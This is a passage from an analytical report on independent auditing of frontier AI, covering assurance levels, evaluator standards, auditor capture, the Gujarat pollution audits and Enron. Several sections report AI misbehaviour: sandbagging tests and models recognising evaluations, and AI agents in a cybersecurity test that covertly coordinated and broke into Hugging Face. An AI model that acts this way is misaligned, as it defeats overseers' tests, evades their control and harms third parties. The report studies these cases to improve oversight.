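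AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the parts they sampled are typical of the rest and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, the developer can't put anything off limits. Auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the developer has to pay them. The auditors should detect most attempts to hide problems, although Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

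AAL-4 is for a sceptical party. The auditors assume that a rich and determined organisation is trying to cheat, so several teams work separately and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues mainly have in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Like ISO 20700, the levels largely let auditors choose their own methods. But they require much more evidence, and an auditor without the required access can't honestly claim the level. Two AAL-1 auditors could still choose tests of very different quality.

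The levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusion, though they are easy to misread as safety ratings. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond much doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without the findings would be telling customers very little. Some of the people who contributed to the framework might also carry out audits under it. Contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, though being listed doesn't mean that they endorse all of it.

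### What developers and evaluators ask of each other

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by the leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' current practice and acknowledges that prescribed standards don't yet exist. It lists three possible functions for outside assessors.

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may repeat important tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold. They may also review the methods, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.
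- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the assessor chooses.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Supplementation isn't really a check on the developer. A biologist who designs a test for a developer that has no biologists does valuable work, but as part of the developer's team. The Forum's report counts all three kinds as "third-party assessment", so a reader who sees the phrase in a company's announcement should ask which kind the company means. The report also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to developers, who are to use it "where appropriate".

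OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, goes into more technical detail. It recommends that evaluators state which of three claims they are testing: that a model has an ability, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another. The right test depends on the claim. To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same tasks, tools and budget. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should give it the best tools and budget a capable user might have.

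Much of this concerns the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model that never completes a long task in a simple harness may complete it in a good one. Performance also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the model is allowed to use. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a score as the result for that budget, not as the most the model can do.

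It also suggests that reports consider the cost of each success:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, but a report that gave only the 2% success rate would sound reassuring.

This advice is credible partly because it goes against OpenAI's interests, since stronger tests tend to make its models look more dangerous. The advice on harnesses needs more care. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its own models at least once in Codex, its coding agent, which is reasonable because many customers use it. But it also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a fixed harness for comparing different companies' models, and a model may perform better in software that its own developer built. A fair comparison would use several harnesses chosen in advance,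 which the playbook also allows.

The playbook covers how to test and report, but not who pays evaluators or who may stop them publishing. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, covers both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, helped write it through the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio says that, in applying the standard, its payment never depends on the results, it controls the analysis, and every public report discloses any funding and the access it had. Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

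Developers and evaluators have each written in most detail about what they want from the other. Developers want evaluators to use better methods, and evaluators want developers not to interfere with their conclusions. The two documents are fairly compatible, and an evaluator could follow both.

Governments have been more cautious. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes measurement and safety institutes from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing tests that software can mark. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and measures of how a model tends to behave. New evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, so this is a sensible place to start,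 but the omitted topics include most of what makes frontier testing difficult. The network warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

### Audit standards boards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argue that writing more standards could make things worse, because the field would fill up with inconsistent standards that people ignore while AI kept changing. They would rather have a permanent board develop and keep updating auditing methods, and they want audits to cover the whole development process as well as the finished system. The fields they take as models include aviation, nuclear power and accountancy.

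The number of standards has grown since then. AIUC has a standard for AI agents, and the Linux Foundation has launched the Appia Foundation to write public specifications for assessing AI systems (Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*). A company can therefore choose whichever standard it finds easiest to pass. A new board would only add another option unless governments or large customers insisted on its rules.

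Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body with more power, an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for the EU, also borrows from the PCAOB. Its taskforce would approve outside evaluators, publish updated standards regularly and identify the kinds of test for which a standard doesn't improve safety. The last duty is unusual and valuable, because organisations that write standards seldom have a reason to recommend against one.

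The table compares the people behind the main documents and proposals.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who pays | Who can block a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Delegates of national standards bodies, often from firms and professions with an interest | National members, buyers of standards and the experts' employers | No single country, but a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it |
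| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | The same developers | The same developers, who govern it |
| OpenAI (playbook) | Its own staff | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AI Evaluator Forum (AEF-1) | Evaluation organisations such as SecureBio | Members contributed the work; developers cover the costs of some of SecureBio's tests | In practice, any developer that refuses access on these terms |
| Audit standards board | Nobody yet; Brundage and colleagues want many members from outside the AI and auditing industries | Nobody yet; they want several sources of funding | Governments, which would give final approval |

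The people most affected by AI systems, such as job applicants, are missing from most of these rows. ISO's process is open to them in principle, but a committee's work takes years, and a company that sells certificates can afford to send someone to every meeting. Brundage and colleagues would reserve seats for outsiders and let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the board. This might protect the board's independence but slow its work, since the governments would have to agree on its standards.

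The developers' veto over AEF-1 is informal but probably the strongest, because a developer that dislikes the rules can choose an evaluator with looser ones.

### Why AI standards date quickly

ISO typically takes about three years to write a standard and reviews it every five. Frontier AI changes much faster. If the length of software task it can complete kept doubling every seven months, as in METR's 2025 estimate, that length would grow over the five years between reviews by a factor of:

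2^(60/7) ≈ 380

NIST, the American government's measurement institute, is preparing a standard on how to test AI. The draft is meant to give a general framework without prescribing methods, because the methods are changing so quickly. A standard that called a one-hour task "difficult", for example, would be badly out of date by its first review. NIST will hand the finished draft to the international standards process, where it expects to have no more say than any other contributor.

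Individual tests can stop being useful in several ways. A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes them, as has nearly happened to FrontierMath. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so that a high score may only reflect memorization. This can happen without the developer cheating, because models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, including discussions of published tests.

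The AI systems being tested have also changed. Early evaluators asked a chatbot questions and graded its answers. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so a standard written for chatbots could miss most of what they can do.

A newer difficulty is that models can notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on questions where high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of the model's knowledge or cancel its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in versions without the threat. This weakens the result as evidence, because a model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its new Claude Mythos 5.2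 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models.

A hypothetical standard from 2024 might tell auditors to give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. An auditor following the same instructions today could record less misbehaviour from a model that was no safer but was better at recognising the test. Publishing the exact scenario would make this more likely, since later models' training data might include it.

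Evaluators can slow this decay by keeping tests secret. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A much higher score on the shared tasks would suggest that a model had learned the test. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026)). But outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a secret test, so they have to trust whoever wrote it.

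### How early to fix a method

Without standards, clients struggle to compare audits. The Frontier Model Forum complains that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare, and a new auditor has to work out from scratch what an experienced one already knows. Common standards would help most with ordinary work, where hundreds of firms sell much the same thing. They would also make it harder for a company to keep changing auditors until it found one whose method it liked.

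People come to depend on a bad method once it becomes a standard. Auditors learn it, software firms build it into their products, and customers write it into contracts. Everyone who has paid for a certificate then has a reason to oppose a better test that they might fail. For example, New York's audit law required impact ratios but not accuracy, and auditors have since built a business around the ratios.

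The risk depends on what the standard fixes. Rules about disclosure are fairly safe to adopt early. If every report gave the model version, the tools, the budget, the access, the source of funding and anything the auditor couldn't examine, readers could compare reports now and reinterpret them later when methods improve. Rules on independence should also last, because a financial tie means much the same thing whatever the model can do. Specific tests and pass marks are much riskier and should carry an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues go further: they want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example when a developer changes a safety filter.

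They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is worth knowing, but if a standard prescribes an inadequate test, the auditors who use it can all reach the same wrong conclusion, much as RAND's Delphi panels could converge on a wrong date.

There is little evidence on whether AI standards improve anything. NIST has outlined how one might evaluate a standard against goals such as reducing harm and increasing public trust. A more direct way to test an audit standard would be to give two groups of similarly skilled auditors the same blind test with planted faults, and ask only one group to follow the standard. If that group found more of the faults without raising more false alarms, there would be a good case for requiring all auditors to use the standard. If the standard only made reports more uniform, its authors should revise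 it before customers and governments come to rely on it.

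## How payment and access can compromise an auditor

A skilled auditor with a good standard can still write a misleading report if an honest one would put too much of their income or access at risk. The usual term is capture, which means that an overseer's judgement or rules come to favour the interests of those it oversees. Capture doesn't require a bribe or even a conscious lie. Outsiders would rarely notice it in AI auditing because the quality of a report is hard to judge.

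### Four routes to capture

The best-known way to compromise an auditor is through fees and repeat business. When a company chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, the auditor has a reason not to upset the company. An auditor with hundreds of clients can withstand losing one, but may still want a reputation for being easy to deal with, since other companies will hear how it treats its clients.

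A developer can also influence an auditor by controlling access. Nobody outside the developer can test an unreleased model without permission, so the developer can favour evaluators who have been cooperative. It can also give evaluators so little time that they are unlikely to find a serious problem.

Staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, and that people who come from AI companies often own shares they can't sell for some time. An assessor hoping for a job offer may hesitate to embarrass the company, and one who owns shares loses money if a critical report lowers their price.

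Auditors and companies can also share an outlook. People who trained together, read the same papers and worry about the same risks are likely to overlook the same things. This is the hardest kind of capture to detect, because nobody has to gain from it and the auditor can be sincere.

An auditor can end one kind of dependence on a developer and still have others. For example, a nonprofit that refuses all fees still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

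### The cost of a harsh report

Suppose an auditor earns 100,000 a year from a client and could keep the client for four more years. The chance of keeping it is 90% after a mild report and 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report then has an expected cost of:

(0.9 − 0.5) × 4 × 100,000 = 160,000

An auditor who cares only about money will write a false report unless the expected penalty is larger than this. The penalty must therefore exceed:

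160,000 / chance of getting caught

If the authorities catch 5% of false reports, the penalty must exceed 3.2 million, or 32 years of the client's fees. If they catch 20%, it must exceed 800,000.

The example simplifies the client's decision to a single choice covering all four years. If the client decided again every year, and the harsh report affected only the first decision, the expected cost would be about 138,000. An auditor who loses a client also saves the cost of doing the work. Many auditors would tell the truth anyway, so the calculation measures the temptation, not how many would give in to it.

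It does show why large fines are a poor solution for a young field. A small AI assurance firm may not have 3.2 million to lose, and its owners could close it and start another because they have no licence that could be revoked. Catching more false reports is more practical, and so is removing the 160,000 by making sure the client can't punish the auditor.

### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

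An experiment in India tested both. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered many of its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

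Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

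- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

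The other plants kept the old rules. Towards the end, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors who invented figures apparently thought it safest to show a plant narrowly complying. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings actually complied, but the rate auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher.

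Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees, while average pay rose by only 21,000. But some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

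About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank by a third to almost a half.

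The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator mainly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for pollution far above the limit. Honest audits probably would have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. With back-checks but no random assignment, leniency would still help an auditor win work. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the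 back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now chooses the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. This suggests that an AI company can pay for an audit without controlling the auditor, if someone else chooses the auditor and sets the price.

Back-checks would be easy for some AI audits, such as those based on impact ratios. They would be harder for frontier models because honest evaluators can reach quite different results, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4 show. A gap between two evaluations would therefore be enough to justify an investigation but not a penalty.

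### Credit ratings

*Making environmental audits honest*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares Gujarat's auditors with the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to their clients' bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally bought ratings by subscription, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issue the debt. An issuer could then hire a different agency if it expected a rating it didn't like.

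The official American inquiry into the crisis found that agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies also relied on bad models and had little data on a nationwide fall in house prices, so payment can't explain all the downgrades. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment contributed. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, so the agency could have done better with the expertise it had. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

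The same agencies did much better with ordinary corporate bonds, although issuers paid for those ratings too. A common explanation is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency can risk offending one, whereas a few large banks arranged most of the mortgage securities and each brought many deals. Frontier evaluators have few potential clients, so their position is closer to that of the agencies when they rated mortgage securities.

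In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. This lowered the reward for a favourable rating on any single deal, but issuers could still choose which agency rated their next deal.

### Unconscious bias

The calculation above assumes that auditors know when they are writing a false report. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The paper calls the process "moral seduction". An auditor accepts one doubtful explanation from a friendly client, then a slightly worse one the next year, and each decision seems reasonable compared with the last.

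Bazerman and Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in ambiguous cases. The auditors were about 30% more likely to approve it when they imagined that the company had hired them. They had no real fee to lose, so taking the client's side seems to have been enough to influence them.

Neither a fine nor a code that asks auditors to be "objective" (the word the largest British consulting firms preferred to "independent") can deter a bias that the auditor hasn't noticed. If Moore and colleagues are right, the only reliable solution is to remove the auditor's tie to the client. The Gujarat results don't settle whether they are right, because auditors who report readings they never took know what they are doing, and because the reforms both removed the tie and increased the risk of getting caught.

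AI auditors may be more prone to unconscious bias than pollution auditors, because they have to interpret more. An auditor must decide whether a strange answer comes from a dangerous tendency or a badly written prompt, and often either reading is defensible. Someone who likes the developer's staff may repeatedly give the model the benefit of the doubt without feeling dishonest.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

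A licence doesn't solve the problem. Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor and one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden large debts and exaggerated its profits for years, and Andersen had approved the accounts.

Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that it overlooked problems to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The combined $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole could easily have survived losing Enron. But the partner in charge of the account and the Houston office depended on it far more. A rule that limits how much of an auditing firm's income comes from one client could fail to prevent this kind of dependence within the firm.

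Andersen also depended on Enron in the other ways. Andersen's staff worked inside Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off the account.

Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and it lost almost all of its business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. The threat of ruin hadn't deterred the people in Houston, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to be caught or had persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable. Afterwards, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator called for companies to change their auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

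### What frontier evaluators depend on

Some frontier evaluators already forgo the kind of fees that compromised Andersen. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its assessments, so losing a client would cost it nothing in the calculation above. But it would lose access to the client's unreleased models, which it needs for much of its core work.

Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need to stay on good terms with developers to test their future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid awkward findings. They add that news coverage of a safety problem can make developers less willing to share information next time. This puts the evaluator under pressure even if the developer never makes a threat.

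Restricted access can also weaken a report without influencing the evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. Evaluators often get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with too little access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and if they find nothing, the developer has no need to have the report softened.

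Evaluators also have to trust the developer to keep the test valid. Brundage and colleagues report that an overloaded provider may substitute a weaker version of a model without notice, and that companies often won't promise not to train on the evaluators' questions. If a developer trains on them, its next model may score better without being any safer.

Confidentiality terms make this hard to study from outside. If a contract lets a developer block publication, the public sees only the reports the developer accepted. Even if every published report were honest, together they could give too favourable a picture.

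Developers commonly give evaluators free credits for running their models. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are less tempting than a fee. But large investigations need a lot of computing, and an evaluator that relies on free credits may not be able to afford the next investigation if the developer withdraws them.

Auditors can also have ties to AI developers through their staff and funders. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage of AVERI both used to work at OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a philanthropic organisation he finances has given millions of dollars to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Such ties can bias an evaluator for or against a company. A former employee may have left because of a disagreement, and a funder with a stake in one developer could gain from criticism of another. Evaluators should disclose both employment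 and funding ties.

The field's shared outlook is similarly mixed. Many evaluators believe AI could cause a catastrophe, so they are unlikely to be complacent. But they may accept the developers' view of which dangers deserve testing, and pay less attention to harms that neither group finds interesting.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI,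 so it didn't use its influence to suppress everything unwelcome.

OpenAI decided which dates the team could investigate. METR gives them as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all its evidence was from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give them as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

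Within those limits, METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. One of these, which OpenAI added, was whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was worth asking because an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to attack in the permitted way. The question also shifted some attention from OpenAI's training to the test.

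The agreed questions did not cover how the agents' reasoning arose in training, which METR itself considered a central question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for investigators to find out what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training had produced them. The team could study the agents' reasoning, but it could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

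OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the terms, and stated on the first page that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is a good practice that other evaluators could copy. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred.

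OpenAI commented on drafts too, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Auditors in most fields let a client correct factual errors. Changes to emphasis and tone are more worrying because they can make the same facts seem less alarming, and readers can't compare the drafts.

METR was unusually frank about the pressure, writing in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The team knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the footnote is strong evidence that concern about access can influence a frontier evaluator that takes no fee, though we can't tell from it how much the report changed.

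The investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes been deceptive. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

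OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It describes the work by METR and Redwood as a "third-party assessment" that had informed OpenAI's analysis. METR hadn't seen the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, but a reader could easily assume that METR had checked it.

Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the terms mattered. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, but praised the investigators for doing what they could. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more evidence. "Independent" seems too strong when the company under investigation set the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove non-public facts. But METR wrote its own conclusions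 and disclosed these terms, which makes the report much more useful than OpenAI's account alone.

### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals deal with one or two kinds of dependence.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The company no longer pays its auditor directly | Refuse access, or stop contributing |
| Assignment by a third party | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Withhold information from whichever auditor arrives |
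| Rotation | The auditor has fewer years of fees to lose | Choose a lenient successor |
| Guaranteed access | The company can't shut out an evaluator after a harsh report | Press for a narrow scope |
| Publication rights | The company can't suppress or soften a finding | Make the finding less likely by limiting access |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff can't move directly between auditor and company | Offer them a job later |

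Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay assessors on behalf of all the contributing companies. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for the largest companies at 2025 spending levels. At the rate AVERI expects to spend on its own staff, $10 million would pay for about 22 people for a year.

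If a fund paid auditors, their income wouldn't depend on any one company's approval. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but AI developers govern the Forum. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop paying, and the fund's managers might come to prefer milder assessors. Companies could reduce this risk by committing to several years of contributions before they know what the assessors will find. The managers would also need something like Gujarat's back-checks, since an assessor with a guaranteed fee could otherwise do very little work.

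Random assignment suits fields with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test frontier models, and they have different specialisms. A lottery might send cybersecurity experts to assess biological risks. The fund could instead pick at random from a short list of teams qualified for the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as an auditor of a frontier developer certainly would.

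Rotation reduces the fees an auditor risks losing by writing a harsh report. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss falls to only 40,000 if the auditor must leave after one more year instead of four. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty then has to exceed 800,000, the same threshold as with four years of fees at stake and a 20% chance. Koivula and Tlaie note that listed companies in Britain must already rotate their auditors. But Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and its auditors still filed false reports, because a lenient auditor could always find another plant. Rotation also removes auditors just as they begin to understand the system.

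An evaluator like METR, which has no fees to lose, would benefit more from guaranteed access and publication rights. Before testing begins, a developer could sign standard terms specifying which model versions and information the evaluator will get and how many working days it will have. The developer could also promise the same access to later models, whatever the evaluator finds. It could accept publication rules like those in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, with a neutral referee to settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues think standard terms would also make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

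They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. But few people have the necessary skills, and some might refuse to work as evaluators if they had to wait a long time before taking a better-paid job. The field would lose fewer good candidates if it instead required people to sell their shares or to stay out of audits of their former employer.

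These measures do little about a shared outlook. Back-checks won't help if the second team has the same blind spots as the first. An evaluator could invite outsiders to review its plan before testing begins, ideally including a critic who doubts that the usual tests measure the right risks.

For compliance audits, having a third party assign the auditor and using back-checks look like the best combination, because many firms can do the work and much of it is easy to repeat. But under the White House accord, each company can still choose its own auditor.

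### The case for close cooperation

Some people who work with developers would object that strict separation produces worse evidence. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports them. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR pointed out in its drafts that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set. It also raised the team's analysis speed limit tenfold, and nine of its researchers answered questions. METR estimates that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

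OpenAI's staff might have given only the original transcripts to an investigator they regarded as an opponent. People who trust an investigator will tell them about a database that no outsider would know to request. Charnock and colleagues observe that deeper access can also protect developers, because evaluators with more time and information are less likely to exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities.

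But a company can help an auditor without controlling the report. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer's engineers help gather the facts, because they know the aircraft best. The manufacturer can comment on what went wrong, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the report. OpenAI's researchers could similarly have explained their data to METR without OpenAI setting the dates or commenting on the tone.

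A fund could measure how much developers influence auditors by sending two equally skilled teams to test each of a dozen new models with the same access. One team would work under the usual terms, while the other would have guaranteed future access and full publication rights. If the second team consistently reported more problems, and later checks confirmed them, the usual terms would be hard to defend.

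In the meantime, an evaluator has to choose between imperfect access and none. METR was probably right to accept OpenAI's terms and describe them publicly, since the public would otherwise know much less about the incident. The NTSB can insist on better terms because it has the legal power to demand evidence, which METR lacks.

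## What government recognition and audit mandates add

METR had to negotiate for rights at OpenAI that a law could have granted, such as choosing which dates to investigate. Governments interested in auditing rarely begin by granting such rights. They can do four different things, each independently of the others.

| What the state does | Effect on the work | An older example | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
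| Requires audits | Companies have to buy the service | Yearly audits of listed companies' accounts | New York City's bias audits of hiring tools |
| Recognises auditors | Buyers can see who has met an official standard, though others may still work | Chartered surveyors in the UK | The professional register under discussion in the UK |
| Restricts who may audit | Nobody else may do the work | Only registered firms may audit a listed company | No clear example, though the EU sets conditions for auditors of large online platforms |
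| Audits for itself | Public employees do the work | Food safety inspections | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models |

New York City has required audits without recognising any auditors, while the British government is working to recognise auditors without requiring any audits.

### Licensing and certification

The case for restricting entry comes from the same theory as the market for lemons. In Akerlof's example, nobody traded second-hand cars whose quality ran evenly from 0 to 2, although buyers valued each one at one and a half times what its owner did. Suppose the state bans every car below a minimum quality m. At a price p, the owners of cars between m and p will sell, so the average quality is (m + p) / 2. Buyers will pay the price as long as:

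1.5 × (m + p) / 2 ≥ p, which means p ≤ 3m

With a minimum of 0.5, the price can reach 1.5 and half of all cars sell. Raising the minimum to about 0.67 allows the price to reach 2, and every car that is still legal sells. The ban creates a market by removing the cars that buyers feared.

If the state raises the minimum to 1, it bans another sixth of the cars, all of them worth more to buyers than to their owners. The remaining cars have an average quality of 1.5, so their price can rise to 2.25. Their owners would therefore prefer the stricter rule, although it prevents useful sales. Leland (1979) similarly concluded in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* that a minimum standard can make a market work better, but that a profession that sets its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low.

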